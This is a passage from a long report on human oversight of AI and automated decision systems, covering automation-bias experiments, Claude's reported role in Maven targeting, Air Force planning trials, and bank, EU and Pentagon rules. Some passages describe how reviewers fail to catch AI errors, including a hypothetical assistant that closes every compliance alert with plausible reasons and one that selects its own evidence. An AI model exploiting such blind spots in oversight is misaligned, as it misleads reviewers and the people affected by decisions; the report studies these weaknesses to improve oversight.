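It is reasonable to compare people using machine advice with the better of the person or the machine alone, because an organisation that has tested both could simply use the better one. The test is demanding, though. An organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its software is better, and the higher of two measured averages is sometimes higher partly by luck.

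The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One experiment in the collection illustrates this well because it used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
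|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, because the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. In the hotel review task, they changed at least 5.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the software. These figures fit that explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

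When an employer buys a system because it outperforms the staff, having those staff review its output is likely to lower its accuracy. The employer may still need a person because the law requires one or because someone has to take over when the software fails. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: taking over when a system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. A pipeline controller who can run the line by hand during a software failure meets the first standard, even if the controller adds nothing on an ordinary day.

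Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier review with newer studies, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

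The agreement between the two reviews is encouraging, but the second covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. It therefore provides little evidence about credit scores or leak alarms. AI agents also found its studies and extracted the data, and its authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

Neither average can predict what will happen in a particular bank or control room, because the true effect differs a lot from one setting to another. In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation between results went beyond what chance would produce. About 85% of the results in the 2024 review came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. The average loss in those tasks was 0.27.

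### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

Many of these experiments recruited members of the public or students. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It asked each of them to choose between two applicants 12 times.

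The applicants were real people who had completed an exercise some months earlier. The job applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The loan applicants had received play money that tripled in value, and had then decided how much to give back to the lender. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two versions of a machine-learning model. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" version used neither. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

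Participants followed the fair and generic versions equally. Without advice, they tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. The fair version removed this tendency, while the generic version led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. The fair version did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices as much with a model as without one.

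EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary of its experiment, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, though the professionals did not copy the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had ignored the grades and chosen at random.

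Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either version of the advice, but they earned no more with advice than without it. The advice did change whom they discriminated against.

How far this applies to lending is uncertain. Years of experience with borrowers are of little use for predicting how a stranger will behave with play money. The researchers also deliberately limited the models to information that participants could see, so neither side knew anything that the other did not. A real loan officer may know something that the score leaves out. (The earlier section on credit scores describes how a bank could test whether such knowledge improves its decisions.)

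The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. They were concerned about not being told whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Without that information, reviewers cannot learn whether their overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

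### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

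People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The interpretation is plausible, but a change of answer is not necessarily a mistake. The main measure does not distinguish people who correct an error from people who give up a right answer because of the advice, so the fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgment or just more stubbornness. A further analysis gives the interpretation some support. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

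Many participants also seem to have been guessing. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) on a question with two possible answers. A person who is guessing has a good reason to change their answer when a thoroughly tested adviser disagrees.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of cases, against 18.2% for the public. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

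The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when they said it was still in training. This description made little difference to the matched group from the public.

This result is encouraging for military training, but the comparison does not establish that training was the cause. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets also had higher practice scores, 77% against 52%. The analysis adjusted for these scores, but that may not remove the whole difference in skill. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

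The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases. This figure is hard to use because it seems to include cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to reject.

### What makes review more or less useful?

Skill at the task seems to matter more than a professional title. In the 2024 review, results did not differ significantly between types of participant. In the mammogram experiment described in the first section, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of experienced radiologists too. In the 2026 review, however, people hired online for small tasks benefited less from AI than other participants.

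A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the cadet study by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

Suppose an update cuts a system's error rate from 10% to 8%, but its operators relax and catch only 20% of the errors instead of 40%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error then rises from 6% to 6.4%. If the update instead cut the error rate to 5%, fewer errors would get through than before, even if the operators caught none.

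Time pressure probably makes checking worse, but the aircraft experiment does not show how much. Its harder rounds had less time and more heavily obscured pictures, and always came last, so the researchers could not separate the effects of time pressure, missing information and tiredness.

The evidence on whether it helps for AI to explain its advice is mixed. The 2024 review found no significant effect, while the 2026 review found that people benefited more from AI that explained its answers. But studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, so the explanations may not be the reason. The bankers and recruiters saw how the model had graded each characteristic of an applicant but still made little use of the overall grade. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes its authors' experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds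 and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The case for independent information, which the crews and controllers in earlier sections often lacked, is stronger in principle. Participants could check the advice against what they saw in the easier aircraft pictures. In the harder rounds, an obstruction completely hid one of the three identifying features, so participants could not verify the adviser's answer however carefully they looked.

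Dividing the work may also help. Nearly all of the systems in the 2024 review gave a person advice on the whole decision, and the person then made it. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations over the better performer, but with so few results it could be chance. The 2026 review had more studies of this kind and again found better results with some division of labour. (A later section covers designs meant to reduce overreliance.)

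### From the laboratory to a real post

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it would be in most real jobs. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, and the AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27% of the time. A controller whose software makes one serious error a year gets less practice at spotting errors and has more time to grow complacent, so might catch a smaller share of them than the experiments suggest. With so few errors to catch, even a small tendency to change correct outputs to wrong ones could cancel the benefit of catching them.

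The stakes were also low. The bankers and recruiters earned about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and the cadets received a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully or make them more afraid to override the system, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

Real operators also have time to learn where their system tends to go wrong, which the cadets, who finished in a median of 12 minutes, did not. Familiarity can improve an operator's judgment, but the leak-detection analyst at Marshall knew his software's weaknesses well and used them to explain away a correct alarm.

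Simulated control rooms come closer to real work because several alarms can sound at once and the plant responds to what the operator does. Abbas, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested AI support in such a simulation and reported that it reduced participants' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation. Both would help during an emergency, but neither measures how often operators catch bad advice. Researchers could test this by having the software misdiagnose some faults while the plant's instruments show the true state, then comparing the operators' performance with that of the software alone.

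The Parliament Magazine mentions child-welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, which is some evidence that human review can catch errors in practice. To know whether review helps overall, researchers would also have to count the correct recommendations that the experts changed.

Measuring how often staff correct a system's errors in real work takes a lot of data. To estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, a company needs roughly 100 system errors for which it knows the right answer. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the company must examine about 10,000 decisions to find them. Armed forces and banks often never learn the right answer. For example, a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

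Some disputes may not have a single right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a reviewer's decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. Someone can check a leak alarm by digging up the pipe, but the company that built a hiring system and the employer that uses it may disagree about what counts as fair. The employer's reviewer could then override a recommendation that the supplier considers correct, and whether the override was a correction or a new error would depend on whose standard is used.

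## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

A leak alarm or a credit score gives the user one result to accept or reject. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give an analyst a page of prose with dozens of claims. The software is trained on very large amounts of text and writes an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the words so far.

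A language model continues text with likely words, and the result can be false. *GenAI*, a guidance page from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, uses the common term "hallucination" for inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Older software can also fill a gap with a false value. Citigroup's order system replaced a missing price with −1, but the minus sign on the trader's screen was a clue to the error. An invented meter reading or intelligence report in a well-written paragraph looks the same as a real one.

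Answers can also vary between runs, because most systems choose each next word partly at random from the likely options. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong, and an analyst asks it 100 questions twice each. If the errors are random, both answers will be right for about 81 questions, only one will be right for 18, and both will be wrong for one. The analyst can remove nearly all the errors by looking into the 18 disagreements. But if the model always gets the same ten questions wrong in the same way, the two sets of answers will match, so asking twice won't expose the errors.

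When a bank assesses a loan with a simple scorecard, it can see how many points each factor took away. A language model can also explain its answer, but it composes the explanation in the same way as the rest of the text, so the stated reason may have had no effect on the answer. Suppose an assistant advises against a loan because, it says, the applicant's credit history is short. A tester can submit the same application with a longer history. If the advice stays the same, something else was enough to produce it. If changing only the postcode changes the advice, there is a serious problem that the explanation did not reveal.

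### One model, four error rates

An engineer can test a pipeline's leak alarm by drawing off oil and recording whether the alarm sounds, and a bank can test a credit score by counting how many borrowers at each score default. A page of prose from a language model has no single outcome to count. The example that follows uses invented figures for 100 one-page briefs, each with 20 factual statements.

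| What counts as an error | Count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 40 of 2,000 statements | 2% |
| A brief with at least one false statement | 25 of 100 briefs | 25% |
| A brief with a false statement that would change the decision | 5 of 100 briefs | 5% |
| A brief that would change the decision through a false statement or an omission | 12 of 100 briefs | 12% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the 2%, but a commander needs to know the 12%. The 12% also takes the most work to measure, because the checker has to read the source material to find what the brief left out. Two checkers may also disagree about whether an omitted fact would have changed the decision.

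If the 40 false statements had been distributed at random among the briefs, they would have affected about 33 of them. In this example they affect 25, because one false statement tends to lead to others in the same brief. A brief that misidentifies a building will probably also misdescribe what happens inside it.

Analysts may never be able to verify some of a language model's statements. A former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Analysts can check a missile launcher's position against a new image, but they may never learn what its commander intended.

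### What did Claude do in Maven?

Maven included Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, and American forces used Anthropic's products during the 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying in March 2026 that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic". Later that month Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Neither statement identifies the tasks Claude performed.

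Accounts of those tasks come mainly from unnamed people. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The BBC's sources gave a similar description in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which appears on MyJoyOnline. They said officials organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, and Claude and other language models then processed the data for tasks such as identifying possible targets. One source, who had seen a demonstration by Palantir, said officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

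These accounts agree fairly well, but "target identification" is vague. It could mean picking out a building nobody had considered, or summarising the file on one analysts had already chosen.

The claim that Claude itself found the first day's 1,000 targets has weaker support. The news site OODA Loop summarises a Washington Post report roughly that way, but in the passage it quotes, three unnamed people describe the work of Maven as a whole. The Arms Control Association writes, without giving a source, that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) judged Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause of the error.

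Accounts also differ on when the military stopped using Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. The BBC's sources said that the military had still been using Claude in operations against Iran the week before. Michael had put the overall transition at about 90%, so some of this use may have been outside Maven, though several sources described Claude as embedded in Maven. (A later section covers the dispute that led to the change.)

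Replacing Claude matters for human oversight because analysts who had learned where it tended to go wrong had to learn the weaknesses of other models during a war. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but neither preference nor speed shows which model makes fewer errors.

Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The public accounts give little idea of what those people read before they approve a target.

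### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published some figures on software that proposes plans. In 2025 it ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first, in April, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reported that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions. The later two experiments gave more specific results.

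| | DASH 2: choose a weapon for a target | DASH 3: propose a course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Valid options from software | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Valid options from people | Accuracy similar to the software's | 48% |

The official accounts do not identify which tools were language models. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's Air Force article on DASH 3, describes precautions against hallucinations, which suggests that some were. The figures are over a year old and come from prototypes, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to check such advice than of what current models can do.

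In DASH 2, two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). If 70% were valid, about 90 of the roughly 300 solutions per problem would be unusable, and a person would need about five hours to check all 300 at one minute each. A commander needs only one good solution, so the share of valid options among those the software ranks highest would be more useful than the overall share, but the article does not give it.

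The errors could be hard to spot. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the experiments. His example was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor under cloud. Such a plan can have the right target, aircraft and timing and still fail because of cloud that it does not mention. He said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options. The official release was more upbeat and said that changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Judging by the release's wording, nobody had tested that change when it was published.

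The DASH 3 results look like a large improvement, but they came from a simulation that did not fully test the same weakness. Henley reports that it could not include weather properly, so organisers introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore do very well in DASH 3 and still choose the wrong sensor on a cloudy day.

The comparison with people was also uneven. The 97% is the best tool's result, and the published results do not give the other tools' shares. The best tool's developers had reformatted the briefing data so that their software could read all of it, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The military participants had about 20 pages to read and one hour to solve unfamiliar problems. Some lacked relevant training, and they worked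 with unclassified approximations of their usual data. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Breaking Defense adds that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the framework his team uses to make a plan that forces can carry out.

Even so, a tool that gives 97% valid plans would leave a reviewer little room for error. By the formula in the previous section, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the invalid plans does more harm than good if they spoil more than about 1.2% of the valid ones. Less than half of the participants' own plans were valid, but spotting a flaw in a finished plan may be much easier than devising a plan under pressure. The Air Force could measure how well operators spot flaws by counting how many invalid plans they reject.

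Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3. One participant said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that her trust in the system had grown as she used it. Her trust may have been well placed, but it does not show whether she would have caught a bad plan.

### Summaries at brokerage firms

FINRA found that its member firms most often use generative AI (software that produces new text or images) to summarise documents and extract information from them. The annual report containing its guidance, dated 9 December 2025, discussed AI agents for the first time, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise.

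A language model that only summarises client files can still determine the advice a client receives. If a client's file says that she will need her savings next year and the summary leaves this out, an adviser may recommend an investment that ties up the money, even if every sentence in the summary is true. FINRA warns that a model's misreading of rules, or inaccurate client or market data, can affect decisions.

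In compliance work, an assistant could close every alert and still look reliable. In the hypothetical bank from the section on bank alerts, closing every alert was right 98.2% of the time. If the assistant also wrote a plausible reason for each closure, an analyst who checked a few dozen of the reasons would probably find nothing wrong and start to approve closures more quickly.

FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check its output for errors and bias. The version matters because a reviewer investigating a bad answer six months later may get a different answer from the updated model. A log can preserve the original answer, but the reviewer can't tell from it why the model gave that answer. Logs also cover only the tools the firm knows about. Debevoise advises firms to train staff and provide approved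 tools, so that staff are less likely to use other tools unsupervised.

FINRA considers agents harder to audit because many steps of reasoning can be difficult to trace. It also warns that agents may go beyond what the user intended or authorised, and that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialised work. The guidance presents these as risks for firms to consider and includes no error rates or case histories, so it does not show how often such problems occur.

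### BP's agreement with Palantir

The Palantir product line that connects language models to Maven is also used in oil production. In 2024 BP agreed to use Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), in which language models would suggest courses of action to staff, according to the companies' announcement on Business Wire. BP had used Palantir's software since 2014, from North Sea platforms to gas fields in Oman. With this software, BP had built a "digital twin", a computer model of its production operations that takes in live data from more than two million sensors.

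According to Hart Energy, a trade publication, the companies said the twin and related tools would make recommendations transparent and guard against hallucinations. They also said security features would limit what the language models could do and keep an auditable record of every decision or action.

Connecting a language model to live data should make it less likely to invent numbers, such as the pressure in a well. But if the sensor is faulty, the model can accurately report a wrong reading and base an otherwise sensible recommendation on it. It may also retrieve the right reading and draw the wrong conclusion. The audit record has the same gap as the alarm log in the first section, since it would not show whether an engineer looked at the well data before accepting the recommendation.

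These claims come from BP and Palantir's description of their own project, not from an independent evaluation. An outside tester could feed known sensor faults into a copy of the digital twin and count how often the assistant's advice relied on the false readings. The tester would also need to record how often engineers noticed this, because Norwegian inspectors found in an earlier case that drilling crews had received little practical training on their automated system.

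### When one assistant gathers the evidence and writes the case

In a traditional targeting process, an imagery specialist might examine the pictures, an analyst read the reports and someone else write the brief. If the brief omitted a report, the analyst could still tell the reader about it. A single language model can search the files, summarise them and write the recommendation. The reader then sees a conclusion and evidence that the same software selected.

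Suppose a file on a building contains 40 documents. The assistant writes a brief that cites six of them, all describing a naval base. A reviewer checks the six and finds every quotation correct. But one of the other 34 is a note saying that the building has a new entrance and a playground. If the reviewer also reads ten of those 34 at random, the chance of finding the note is about 29%. A search for words such as "school" might find it at once, but the reviewer would first have to think of a civilian use that the brief never mentions.

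Asking the assistant to argue the other side may help if it searches the files again, but it has little material for a counterargument if it works from the same six documents. A second language model has the same problem, so agreement between Claude and ChatGPT is weak evidence when both have read only the documents that one of them selected.

The reviewer therefore has to repeat some of the search, which uses up part of the time the software saved. If an analyst needed three hours to prepare a brief by hand and the assistant does it in a minute, an hour of independent checking still leaves a saving of almost two hours. A manager who expects to save the full three hours has not allowed time for the check.

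Smaller teams add to the problem. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, mostly before Claude was added to Maven, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment cited by CSIS. The productivity gain is impressive, but it means far fewer people have read any of the underlying material.

One US official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office, partly so that they learn to use it. A supervisor who receives such work cannot tell from the prose which sentences reflect the analyst's own reading and which came from the model. The supervisor could ask which source documents the analyst had opened.

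## Who answers for an error, and how do outsiders learn of it?

A supervisor who approves an AI-written brief may have to answer for it without knowing which documents anyone opened. Industries differ widely in whether they hold the supervisor, the software supplier or the owner of the data responsible. Banking rules make the bank responsible and, in Britain, a named executive as well. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons barely covers software that only recommends targets.

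### Bank models in the United States and Britain

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with the new version.

A footnote limits this promise by preserving the agencies' power to act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation worded the promise more narrowly in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner who finds an untested model would therefore have to argue that it endangers the bank, which is easier after a loss.

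The agencies still recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. This recommendation was in the 2011 guidance, but JPMorgan's investment office still lacked much of this kind of review in 2012, and the guidance did not prevent the loss.

The new definition of a model covers complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most rule-based software, so it would not cover Knight Capital's router or fixed order limits like Citigroup's. It would cover JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, but the faulty formula was a division in a spreadsheet, and a reviewer who took the exclusion too literally might not check it.

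In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance, its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems. A machine-learning model that scores loans or flags payments still falls under the general guidance, but written scenarios like TD Bank's probably do not. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

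The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", but they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. It suggests that a bank should be able to name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

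By June, US bank examiners were asking banks about human oversight of AI and "kill switches" during routine examinations, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they also wanted to know whether people remained involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both are Reuters reports that rely on unnamed sources.

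On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. It includes human approval for consequential decisions and records good enough to reconstruct what a system did, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The OCC said the framework creates no new requirements. A bank can therefore prepare for examiners' questions but has no fixed standard to meet.

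In Britain, the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Like the American guidance, it sets out expectations and is not a statute, but it does not exclude generative AI. It asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. It also expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for its whole approach to model risk.

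British regulators can penalise a senior manager personally if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In an error like Citigroup's, the person at risk would be the executive in charge of trading controls, who could have known for years that a hard block was missing, rather than the trader who dismissed the pop-up. Regulators have to prove their case, however, and in the Citigroup notices they penalised only the firm.

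In 2023 the PRA used this power to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. The software supplier had assured TSB that it was ready, and the PRA found that Abarca had not checked those assurances well enough. A bank that relies on a supplier's assurances when it buys a credit model is in a similar position, although the TSB case did not involve AI.

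### What the EU's AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

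Neither article sets a minimum review time or requires information from outside the system. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, as the analyst's mistake at Marshall showed. A supplier might satisfy this part of Article 14 with training and an on-screen reminder, without measuring how many errors the overseers catch.

The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must generally confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this for a loan refusal.

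Its list of high-risk uses covers some of this field:

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Scoring a company's creditworthiness | Not listed |
| Detecting financial fraud | The credit-scoring entry exempts it |
| Safety components in supplying gas, water, heating or electricity | Yes |
| Safety components of an oil pipeline | That entry does not mention oil |
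| Systems used only for military purposes | Outside the Act |

The Act's definition of AI narrows the list further, because it generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The leak detection at Marshall would therefore probably fall outside the Act even on a gas line. The military exclusion depends on how an organisation uses a system, so a language model sold to banks and armies must still comply with the Act in its civilian uses.

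The duties for the high-risk uses in the table were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Until then, a refused borrower has to rely on older law, such as the data protection rule in the SCHUFA case. Once the duties apply, suppliers will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the Act does not generally require them to tell the public.

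### Does the US weapons directive reach target lists?

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It applies only to weapon systems.

The directive could reasonably apply to a Tomahawk missile and require tests of whether the missile goes where its operator sends it, as both missiles did at Minab. The directive has no comparable test for a program that put the school on a list for people to approve.

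CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Bondar and Mande, argues that this boundary is out of date because software increasingly decides what the weapons will strike. They want the directive to cover any software that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. Their proposal would close an important gap, but it would still not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person approves each strike. Even a formal approval that takes a few seconds would keep a system outside their definition.

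A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 version was in force at the time of the Minab strike.

Some in Congress feared that the update would weaken the policy. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of a revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their own judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked about protections when people use targeting recommendations from decision-support software.

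A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to a system like Maven.

The word "appropriate" does not specify how much oversight is required. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in 2025 for "meaningful human control". An officer could claim to meet any of these standards after spending either 20 seconds or an hour on each name.

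The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, from a 2021 memo, that apply beyond weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, though some projects were at an early stage.

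Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but the staffing figure is more informative. By February 2026, the office that helps teach these principles across the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts it could fill, and the GAO thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest.

### When the data, the software and the decision belong to different organisations

For the Minab strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data, Palantir supplied the software and Centcom's commanders gave approval. Palantir denied responsibility for the data. Each organisation can point to a real failure by another, and any of the three might have prevented the strike by finding the outdated record.

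The EDPS warns organisations against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The last person to approve is easy to identify because the log records their name and the time, while a decision five years earlier not to connect two databases may have no single author. Blaming the approver is fair if they ignored good evidence, but much less fair if the organisation gave them 20 seconds to decide and a screen showing no other source.

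Contracts can leave the operator with most of the cost of an error. American Banker reports that suppliers typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays $2 million a year for a credit model and a fault in the model costs it $50 million, a supplier with such a cap pays at most $2 million, or 4% of the loss. The supplier therefore has less financial reason than the bank to find the fault, but the bank may not have access to the code.

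In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expects banks to validate the models they buy, even when the supplier keeps the code secret. A bank can do part of this without seeing the code, by comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, though for a loan this may take years.

Nobody can divide responsibility for an error without records of who did what. This was a concern in the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) programme, which connects sensors, data and commanders so that a unit can share one picture of the battlefield. According to CSIS, the programme started in July 2025 and gave prototype contracts to teams led by Anduril and Lockheed Martin.

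In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer for the programme wrote a memo rating Anduril's early prototype a very high risk. The Army could not control which users saw which data, see what they did with it or verify that the software was secure. Reuters and Breaking Defense reported the memo the following month.

If a false report had entered such a system, an investigator might not have been able to tell who added it or who read it before a strike. The memo describes weaknesses in a prototype, and the press reports identified no resulting harm. Army officials said in October that they had mitigated the problems, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Their account is plausible because early testing is meant partly to find faults, but the Army and its supplier are the only public sources for the fixes.

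### Anthropic and the Pentagon

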